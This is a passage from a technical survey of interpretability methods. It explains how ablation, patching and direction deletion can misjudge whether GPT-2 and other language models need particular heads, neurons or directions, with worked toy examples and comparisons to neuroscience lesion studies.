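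Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may clash with the other activations and produce a combination that never arose in training. Only the harm from deletion is evidence about whether the model needed the component's information.

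Their remedy is to search for the least harmful constant. Write $M(x)$ for the model's output and $M_C(x,a)$ for its output with component $C$ set to $a$. Optimal ablation uses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_C(x,a),\,M(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated output departs from the original. The same $a^*$ goes into every run, so it can't reveal which input the model is processing. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can do better on average. Drawing the value at random from other runs can't either, because its expected loss is an average over constants that are each at least as bad as the best one.

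On IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation for the median head or MLP. For a typical component, then, most of the loss under zero ablation comes from choosing zero as the replacement value.

| Replacement | Question it answers | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss (median component, IOI) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the component writes nothing? | 11.1% |
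| Mean over the task's inputs | What happens if it writes only what these inputs have in common? | 33.0% |
| Resample: its value on a random other input | What happens if it describes the wrong input? | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual: its value on a matched prompt without the relevant property | What happens if it misdescribes that property alone? | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | How well can the rest of the model do without its information? | 100% |

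In the two-head model from the previous section, with the offset at $-8$, replacing $a_1$ with zero or with its value from input B makes the answer on input A wrong. But fixing $a_1$ at 4 on every input gives scores of $+1$ on A and $-3$ on B, which are both right, because the second head already distinguishes the inputs. The model therefore needs $a_1$ to add a certain amount to the score, but it doesn't need the information in $a_1$.

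Optimal ablation and mean ablation both need test inputs with varied answers. If the answer to every test prompt is "Rome", optimal ablation can replace a component's output with a constant that promotes "Rome". The component will then appear dispensable even if it supplies the answer every time. Similarly, on input A alone, the best constant for $a_1$ is its ordinary value, 5, so the replacement changes nothing. Mean ablation fails in the same way.

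### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues traced most of the IOI behaviour to 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend to the names in the sentence and copy the right one to the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer. One would expect removing all three to ruin the task.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the main name movers lowers the logit difference between the two names by only about a tenth on their prompts, from 2.57 to 2.29. Wang and colleagues had already found the reason, a group of eight backup name movers that contribute little until the main ones are removed. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference roughly triples after the removal, from 0.57 to 1.68.

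The ablation result still shows that the name movers are not necessary, since GPT-2 small can do the task without them, but it does not show that they do nothing in an ordinary run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of restoring and corrupting a single head. Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The two figures would be equal if the heads' contributions were additive. The discrepancy of $-2.281$ is an interaction, meaning that the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In a clean run, the rest of the model makes the head nearly redundant.

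Whole layers show the same pattern in a larger model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts, substituting activations from other prompts. They compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what a layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, which they found by passing the layer's output straight through the final matrix. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and everything after it recomputes. One would expect the total to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation also deprives later layers of their input. For most layers and prompts it was smaller, because later layers changed their output to offset the loss:

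$$\text{total loss} = \text{direct contribution} - \text{compensation}.$$

At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly contributes 2 logits would then register as 0.6 under ablation. The response was also regular. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in what later layers did about it. (This is a measure of predictability and should not be read as the share restored.)

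McGrath and colleagues found two sources of compensation. In the first, which they named the Hydra effect, a later attention layer contributes more when an earlier one is removed, so a small ablation effect hides a real contribution. In the second, late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lower it less when an earlier layer adds less to it. Suppose such an MLP always cancels 1.4 of the 2 logits that a layer writes. The layer's net contribution to the intact model is then 0.6, which is what ablation measures. The direct effect of 2 overstates that contribution, and no other component acts as a backup. By layer 23, nearly all of the response was of this second kind.

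It is unclear why a network should be robust to damage that never occurs in use. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, but DeepMind trained this model without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that still work after such damage.

### Removing components together

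Neuroscientists have found this kind of redundancy in the control of eye movements. Two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, each connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, animals recover from the permanent loss of either area, and the deficit lasts only if they lose both. The equivalent test in a network is to ablate components together. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

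Nobody can try every combination, so the recent methods try to find the informative ones. Gong and colleagues start from a set $S$ that the researcher already believes does the job, and ask which other components matter more once $S$ is gone. With $z_K$ for the model's logits after removing a set $K$, and $\mathcal{E}$ for the size of a change in the logits, the score of a candidate $u$ is

$$\mathrm{growth}(u \mid S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

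The capped model from the previous section, $s=\min(a_1+a_2,6)-4$, shows why this works. On input A, lowering $a_2$ from 5 to 1 does not change the score. With $a_1$ already lowered to 1, the same change takes the score from $+2$ to $-2$. The size of the effect on the score therefore grows from 0 to 4, whereas lowering an irrelevant head would have no effect in either case.

With the three name movers as $S$, the method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best score computed from the intact model alone did so 66.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. To test whether comparable damage would reveal the same heads, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall disturbance of the output. Removing those sets instead gave about 40%, so the backups are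 specific to the name movers.

Growth alone doesn't prove that a component responds to the damage. In the capped model, $a_2$ outputs 5 whether or not $a_1$ is intact, and its growth comes entirely from the cap. Gong and colleagues therefore added a freezing test. They removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their values from the intact model, so those heads could not compensate. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight (with a wide spread). In GPT-2 small, the selected heads therefore do change their output and account for much of the repair. The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. Growth agreed in sign with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

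Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, block the compensation instead. They corrupt a set of components while pinning some later ones to their clean values. Without pinning, the backup name movers look more important than the main ones (0.74 against 0.14), but with pinning the order reverses (0.60 against 1.16). The pinned score describes which components contribute most in an ordinary run. The unpinned score is more useful for predicting the effect of deleting the name movers, because a deployed model will compensate.

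Their search method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads to corrupt together, starting with large sets and shrinking them. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, it scored 0.65 on a measure of how much damage small sets do, against 0.64 for exact ablation of one head at a time. The gain is surprisingly small, given how badly single ablations misjudge the name movers. On these tasks, single ablations seem to find most of the components that matter but fail on particular ones. JuntaLearner had a clearer advantage in speed on the largest model, where it took about 15 minutes instead of 97.

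Joint ablation can also produce results that are hard to interpret. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the other Vaidyanathan paper, corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted, because those heads were by then pushing the output towards the wrong name. A larger ablation can therefore lower the logit difference less than a smaller one contained within it, so the size of the drop doesn't increase steadily with the number of necessary components removed.

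The same experiments suggest that only some of the eight "backup" heads are true reserves, while others contribute in parallel with the name movers. Wang and colleagues had singled out four of the eight as behaving like name movers, but for three of those four, corrupting the name movers barely changed how much the backup mattered. Other backups changed more. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from harming the task to helping it.

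### When the ablation does the damage

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is, as an experiment on rats shows. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats that learn this keep the skill after surgeons permanently destroy their motor cortex. But when the researchers used a drug to briefly silence a much smaller part of the motor cortex in five trained rats, their performance collapsed. One of these rats later had its motor cortex permanently destroyed too, and ten days after the surgery it pressed the lever as it had before.

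They found the same conflict in zebra finches, where they could trace the cause. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the area thought to generate the timing of the song. Birds whose Nif was permanently destroyed sang normally when they resumed singing two days later, but birds whose Nif was injected with a drug sang within 20 minutes and produced something like the babble of a juvenile. Injecting the drug just above Nif had no such effect, so the babbling was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

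Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. HVC's background activity fell sharply at once and recovered over the following hours, and by the second day the song had returned to its old form. HVC evidently relied on Nif for a steady level of input, not for information about the song, and it malfunctioned until its neurons adjusted to the loss.

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that recovery after a lesion is ambiguous, because another area may have learned to do the damaged area's job. Otchy and colleagues chose skills to test that would exclude relearning. The animals had no chance to practise between the lesion and the test, and they returned to their own idiosyncratic movements and songs.

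An ablated network is like the drugged bird because the experimenter always measures the acute effect: the weights are fixed, so later layers never adjust to the missing input. Retraining would let the network adjust, but the network could also learn a new solution. The optimal constant is probably the closest substitute for the finch's recovery, since it restores the expected level of input but not the content. In the two-head model, the constant 4 does for $a_2$ roughly what the neurons' adjustment did for HVC.

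Silencing too much or too little tissue also causes errors. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, silencing that spreads past the target exaggerates the deficit, while sparing part of the target can leave enough tissue to support the behaviour and hide the target's role. Interpretability researchers risk the second error whenever they delete a single direction.

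### Deleting a direction can leave the information behind

Researchers can ablate, or remove, a direction found by a probe and check whether the model still performs its task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of test. A probe can read information that the model never uses, so the test removes a property and measures the change in the model's behaviour. The paper found no correlation in the language model BERT between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model depended on it.

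Everything turns on whether the property is really gone. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this for the common shortcut of deleting only the one direction that the probe found. The deletion subtracts from each activation $h$ its component along the probe's unit direction $w$:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w.$$

Jiang then trained a fresh probe on $h'$. If the deletion had worked, the new probe should have failed. The tests covered five kinds of small network on three tasks: tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), the order of three items through a series of shuffles, and how deeply brackets are nested. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. For a transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion.

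Suppose a network stores a binary value $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $h'=(0,y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. Although $y$ is still available, the researcher's conclusion depends on which copy later layers read. If they read the first, performance collapses, and the researcher concludes that the model needs $y$. If they read the second, performance is unchanged, and the researcher concludes that it doesn't.

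Jiang concludes that deleting a single direction shows nothing about necessity, whether the drop is large or zero. This is right about whether the model needs the information. But a large drop does show that the model depends on that direction, which makes the direction a necessary component in the sense defined earlier. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by close to a third, while nesting depth stayed perfectly readable. The model therefore needed the direction, but the experiment didn't establish whether it needed the depth information.

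To remove the information itself, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, the erasure method behind amnesic probing:

1. train a probe and delete its direction;
2. train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too;
3. continue until no linear probe beats chance, or until the budget of directions runs out.

Deleting dozens of directions could harm a network regardless of what they encode, so Jiang compared each result with the result of deleting a random subspace of the same dimension. Jiang measured the relative loss, which is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears.

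Deleting the whole subspace reversed the verdict. On parity and the shuffling task, it caused a loss of between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, whereas deleting a single direction had caused a loss of at most 4.9%, and deleting random subspaces caused a loss of under 4%. The results were similar for two larger pretrained models fine-tuned on parity. The relative loss was 0.71 for Pythia-160M, a transformer, and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, which has a different design. Deleting random subspaces, also with 256 dimensions, caused losses of 0.024 and 0.013 respectively.

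The erasure was usually incomplete in the pretrained models, where only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the budget ran out. The losses also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. On the bracket task, the full budget removed 100 of a small network's 128 dimensions, and random deletions of that size were also destructive. Removing 32 dimensions gives a cleaner comparison, with the transformer losing 0.83, against 0.04 for a random subspace.

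In most of the small networks trained on parity or shuffling, Jiang also erased the variable at the last layer. Only a normalization step and the output layer follow that layer, and the erased variable is the answer, so a large loss there is not surprising. The one exception was a Mamba network trained on parity. Deleting 23 directions brought the probe down to 51.4%, about chance, but the network's performance didn't drop. The parity must have survived in some form that a linear probe can't find, because even a successful erasure removes only what the probe could detect.

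### Controls for a necessity claim

The most basic control is to compare an ablation with random ablations. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, looked for the components behind code models' preference for Python. They ranked components by the drop after mean ablation, extracted a circuit from the top-ranked ones, and compared its effect under patching with that of 30 random sets of the same size. The circuit beat the random sets in 1 of 15 combinations of model and language when they kept 12 components, and in 6, including that one, when they kept 40. A report that a behaviour is or isn't localized therefore has to state how many components the search could keep.

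Matching the size may not be enough. Deleting a direction along which activations vary a lot does more damage than deleting one along which they barely vary, so Jiang also compared probe directions with random directions of similar variance. This comparison also exposed a false negative in the pretrained Mamba, where the parity probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, so the near-zero drop from deleting it was uninformative. Gong and colleagues' sets are an even stricter control because they are matched on the damage caused by removing them.

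Comparison with a random set won't reveal whether a component is needed for every task, as the first MLP in GPT-2 small may be. To find out, the researcher has to measure other behaviours too. *Slaying the Hydra* subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. On four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads selected by a popular gradient-based approximation of ablation effects hurt the target task about as much as removing those selected by the best methods. But on three of the five, the approximation's overall score after the subtraction was negative, so the removals mostly caused general damage.

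When the claim is about information, the refit check requires only one extra probe. Researchers should report the probe's remaining accuracy alongside the drop in performance, because if performance doesn't drop but the probe is still 99% accurate, the result is no evidence that the model can do without the information. When an ablation has no effect and the claim is that the component plays no part, researchers should repeat the ablation with the likely substitutes removed or frozen. Current methods make this practical for heads, although Gong and colleagues' method only finds substitutes for a set that someone has already identified.

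A claim of necessity also has to specify its inputs, including those that supplied the replacement values. Kumar and colleagues measured a preference of about 1.6, on a scale that runs to 2, with prompts built to force a choice of language. On ordinary code the same models scored about 0.01, and no intervention had any effect because there was no preference left to change. In GPT-2 small, head 5.5 helps to detect that a name is repeated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted each head using prompts with three different names, and head 5.5 ranked second of 144 heads by the resulting damage. It fell out of the top 26 when the corrupted prompts swapped the two names instead, because both versions repeat a name and the head's contribution hardly changes.

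## Sufficiency: what restoring or isolating a component shows

Many components are sufficient to restore a behaviour but not to produce it in isolation. A restoring patch supplies an activation that the network has already computed, whereas an isolated component has to recompute that activation from whatever inputs it still receives.

### Restoring the last step

In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example from Heimersheim and Nanda, restoring the final neuron was enough to bring "Prize" back in a run on random words. The same neuron fails the isolation test. This test runs the prompt "Nobel Peace" but uses values from random words for the two word vectors and for the output of the head that copies "Nobel". The neuron recomputes its activation from those values, so the model does not predict "Prize".

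Instead of restoring the neuron itself, a researcher could recover the answer by restoring "Nobel" where it enters the head and "Peace" where it enters the neuron, because the head and the neuron would then produce their usual outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda call such a set a cross-section of the circuit, meaning that every route from the prompt to the answer passes through it. To preserve the answer while corrupting everything else, the researcher has to leave three connections clean: "Nobel" to the head, the head to the neuron, and "Peace" to the neuron.

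In every transformer, the final residual stream at the last position is a trivial cross-section. The next-token logits depend only on that vector, so restoring it brings back the clean answer on any task. A successful restoration therefore shows that the restored components carry enough information to produce the answer, but earlier layers may have computed that information. The recovery that Meng and colleagues found at layer 15 has the same limit, because the restored vector includes whatever the earlier layers had computed about the subject.

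### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers mostly apply the isolation test to whole circuits. A circuit is faithful if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as complete if ablating it does as much damage as ablating every component under consideration. A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary components. The entire network is always faithful and complete, so a circuit is informative only if it is also small. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit.

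Redundancy makes it hard to satisfy all three. For example, in the two-head model with the offset at $-4$, we can ablate a head by replacing its value with the one it has on input B.

- The circuit $\{a_1\}$ is faithful in the sense that it still gives answer A on input A, with a score of $5+1-4=+2$. It is incomplete, because ablating $a_1$ in the full model also leaves $+2$, whereas ablating both heads gives $-2$.
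- The circuit $\{a_1,a_2\}$ is faithful and complete. It is not minimal, because either head alone would still give the right answer.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their IOI study by using a weaker definition of minimality, under which a component belongs in the circuit if removing it matters after some other members have been removed. This definition includes $a_2$, because removing it matters once $a_1$ is gone. They also made completeness stricter by requiring the circuit to behave like the model when any subset of the circuit's members is removed from both. Without this requirement, a circuit that omits the backup heads could pass as complete.

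### What a faithfulness score depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish four ways to test a circuit by patching.

| Prompt | What the researcher overwrites | Expected result for a good circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | The behaviour fails |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | The behaviour returns |
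| Clean | Everything else, with corrupted values | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Everything else, with clean values | The behaviour stays absent |

Restoring the circuit is equivalent to corrupting everything else in the two-head model, but not in a transformer. There, components outside the circuit keep computing after a restoring patch and can pass the clean signal on. Suppose a proposed Nobel circuit contains the head and the vector for "Peace" but omits the neuron. Restoring these parts brings back "Prize", because the omitted neuron now receives clean inputs and completes the computation. The isolation test would reveal the omission because it corrupts the neuron too.

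For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's. Other researchers report the recovery fraction, which subtracts the corrupted run's score from both values before dividing. If the full model scores $+4$, the corrupted run $-2$ and the circuit $+1$, the first formula gives $1/4$, or 25%, and the second gives $3/6$, or 50%.

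Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87%. They had described the circuit as a set of connections between components (edges) at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially. Ablating edges at specific token positions, which matches the original hypothesis most closely, gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's preference for the right name was stronger than the full model's. Using activations from random other prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position, and some combinations of settings gave scores below zero. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations.

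The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives $2.25/2.25$, or 100%, because the circuit is too low by 1 on the first prompt and too high by 1 on the second. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, with an average of 187.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit also reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

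Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from known programs to test whether one ablation method is the correct one. One of these transformers outputs, at each position, the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". A connection from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with its value on another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection seems not to belong in the circuit. Replacing the value with zero destroys the position information, so by this test the connection does belong. Earlier researchers had scored three circuit-finding algorithms against the circuit that zero ablation requires, although the algorithms themselves used replacement values from other inputs. All three scored imperfectly against that circuit but perfectly against the circuit that matches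 their own ablation.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the task definition. For IOI, zero ablation also includes the components that determine that the next word should be a name, while mean ablation takes that context as given and covers only the choice between names. This seems right, so "the circuit is 87% faithful" is incomplete without the type of ablation, just as "the head is necessary" is incomplete without a replacement value.

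*Certified Interventional Fidelity* formalizes the point by defining a score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1 therefore tests a different claim from swapping it with probability 0.5. The paper's simplest bound requires $\ln(40)/(2\times0.05^2)$, or about 738, tests to estimate an average of scores between 0 and 1 to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. To keep recovery scores in that range, the method counts anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0. This limits the effect of outliers but hides cases where a circuit overshoots the full model.

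### Circuits found by sufficiency and tested by removal

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, selected circuits for sufficiency and then tested whether the models needed them. They used pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. They scored each model by its average logit for more than 400 nouns for people, minus its average logit for a similar number of inanimate nouns. For each model, they kept only the pairs where the score favored the correct kind of noun for both prompts, between 45% and 50% of the 9,532 pairs.

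They studied GPT-2 small and three models with three or four billion parameters. They ranked the edges with EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. They then copied the clean values of the top-ranked edges into the corrupted run, adding edges until average recovery reached 85%. They call this recovery faithfulness, but the procedure they describe tests sufficiency to restore. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges, and the other models needed between 7% and 13%. Random sets of the same size recovered at least 85 percentage points less.

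Corrupting only the top 20 edges in a clean run reduced the score to between 0.014 and 0.056, depending on the model. Punzo and colleagues also tried other sets of 20 from the top 200 edges, and none brought the score below 0.58. So a circuit of a thousand or more edges, chosen because it was sufficient, contained a very small set that was necessary.

The 20 edges may not be where the model computes which kind of noun should follow. The connection from the input to the first MLP has one of the highest scores, but the first MLP contributes little directly to the final preference, which comes mostly from later MLPs. If the 20 edges include the main routes that carry the verb into the network, corrupting them is almost the same as changing the verb in the prompt, and almost any behaviour that depends on the verb would fail.

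Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup circuit by deleting the 20 edges and searching again. The best circuit they found recovered between 0.016 and 0.056. This adds little to the ablation result, because the whole network without those edges already scored about as low.

The circuits also depended on the prompts. With passive sentences from another dataset and proper names as the possible completions, the full models were right in 84% to 94% of cases, but the circuits in only 5% to 52%. When only the sentences or only the completions changed, most of the circuits did much better.

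Yao and colleagues set a threshold for necessity and sufficiency together. They studied whether a model continues "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". They measured necessity as the fraction of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when the component is mean-ablated. To measure sufficiency, they gave the component its value from the other sentence and calculated how far the preference moved towards the other verb, as a fraction of the full difference between the sentences. They preferred this measure to faithfulness because "everything else" is hard to define for a single component.

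The two measures always agree in a balanced additive model. Suppose the preference is $+3$ on one sentence and $-3$ on the other, and a set of neurons contributes $+2$ and $-2$ of that. Mean ablation lowers $+3$ to $+1$, a loss of two thirds. Swapping lowers it to $-1$, a drop of $4$ out of the full difference of $6$, which is also two thirds. A discrepancy therefore suggests that components interact or that the two sentences are not mirror images. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head carry the main signal for agreement. This circuit also worked on other sentence types and on Wikipedia text, so it generalizes better than the animacy circuits.

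A circuit can pass causal tests and still provide little information about its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each task, they identified the top 10% of components on each of 1,000 examples and defined the circuit as the components that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then compared the accuracy lost by zeroing the circuit with the accuracy lost by zeroing a random set with the same mix of heads and MLPs. They repeated the procedure with individual neurons in place of heads and whole MLPs.

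| Measure (EAP-IG) | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

For most tasks, removing the circuit of heads and MLPs did more harm than removing the random set, so these circuits passed a test of necessity. But removing the circuit for one task, such as addition, harmed unrelated tasks about as much as removing their own circuits did. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied so much between examples that they hardly describe a task as a whole.

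Li and Subramani tested these circuits by removal, but their results also bear on sufficiency. To work in isolation under zero ablation, a circuit has to include the components that every task needs, such as those for the early processing of tokens. Adding them raises faithfulness without explaining anything about the particular task. The search method also affects which components end up in the circuit. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

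### How patching a direction can use an inactive pathway

Researchers can also restore a single direction within a component. To patch direction $v$, a vector of length one, from run A into run B, they change only the part of B's activation that lies along $v$:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the model's answer through a pathway that was inactive in both runs. Two dimensions are enough to see how. Let an activation be $h=(d,r)$, and suppose that later layers read only $r$, which they add to the score for answer A. The activations are

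$$h_A=(2,0), \qquad h_B=(-2,0).$$

The coordinate $d$ distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, so Makelov, Lange and Nanda call it causally disconnected. The coordinate $r$ could affect the output but is 0 on both inputs, so they call it dormant. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the output. Patching the whole activation turns $h_B$ into $(2,0)$, and the component still adds 0 to the score.

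Now patch the diagonal direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$.

1. The activations have the projections $v\cdot h_A=\sqrt2$ and $v\cdot h_B=-\sqrt2$, which differ by $2\sqrt2$.
2. The patch therefore adds $2\sqrt2\,v=(2,2)$ to $h_B$.
3. The result is $(-2,0)+(2,2)=(0,2)$.
4. Later layers read $r=2$ and add 2 to the score. If input B's score was $-1$, it is now $+1$, and the answer flips to A.

The difference between the inputs came from $d$ and the effect on the output came from $r$, although the two are not linked in ordinary runs. A researcher who saw only the flipped answer would conclude that the model stores the distinction along $v$ and uses it there.

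Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They ran one search in the 3,072 internal activations of the MLP in layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. According to Wang and colleagues, this MLP plays no significant part in the task. Its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions are disconnected. Each patch came from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, and a fully successful patch would make the model prefer the wrong name.

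| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

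At 100% the two names are level. For the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that the three name mover heads don't use to compute where to attend. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP has the opposite of the intended effect. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which every update to a token position must pass through, and confirming their role with other experiments.

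### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. Their main technical argument is that removing the disconnected part can also make a genuine direction look illusory. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into $h=(x,0,x)$ and outputs $2h_2+h_3=x$. The signal travels through $h_3$, and patching $h_3$ from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. But the direction $(0,0,1)$ has a disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$. Patching with only the remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$, raises the output to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

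That figure depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45. The patching formula assumes a vector of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, which Wu and colleagues expected it to enlarge. The toy network doesn't support the test either. Its illusory direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, leaves a remainder that points the same way, so it also gives 5 after rescaling and passes. The test can't distinguish between the two directions because the network has only one output. In GPT-2, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions and the test can distinguish between directions, as the table shows.

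Wu and colleagues' other objections don't depend on this calculation. They regard a patch that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since they had obtained rates of around 85% in an earlier study of a different model. They add that the logit measure can overstate a change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that reliably removes half the logit difference is significant. Both positions are reasonable, but low flip rates don't rule out real structure. When Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in layer 8 separately, none flipped any answers, although the attention layer as a whole flipped about 48%.

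Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions for facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues criticize this experiment more convincingly. Each search used a single pair of facts and tested the direction on the same pair, so it could have succeeded by finding any direction that produces that one answer. The IOI experiment avoided this problem by testing on new names and sentence templates.

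Both groups agree on most of the measurements, and Wu and colleagues reproduced the low flip rate in the MLP and the high one in the residual stream. The two groups disagree about how to describe a component whose parts cancel. In the two-dimensional example, $r$ is the difference between the projection on $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the projection on $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, divided by $\sqrt2$. Both projections are $\sqrt2$ on input A and $-\sqrt2$ on input B. One could say that the component carries the distinction twice, with opposite effects that always cancel until the patch disturbs them. Makelov and colleagues concede that their experiments can't exclude this description, but they consider it unlikely. Their best evidence is that DAS found an even stronger direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding a direction there can't show that training built it. Changing the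 direction can change the output, but "illusion" seems a fair word for the claim that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs.

### Restored values and chosen values

A restoring patch uses a value that the network produced on a real input, whereas in steering the researcher may choose any value. A direction is dormant if patching in its values from other inputs has almost no effect on the output, but steering it to some other value changes the output substantially. The part $c$ in the two-head model is dormant.

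Patching a direction falls between restoring and steering. In the two-dimensional example, the projection on $v$ comes from a real run, but no input produces the activation $(0,2)$. Adding 2 to $r$ directly would have had the same effect on the output, so this patch is evidence about controllability. Patching the whole component gives it an activation that a real input produces, but can still combine that activation with corrupted ones elsewhere that would not occur with it on any real input.

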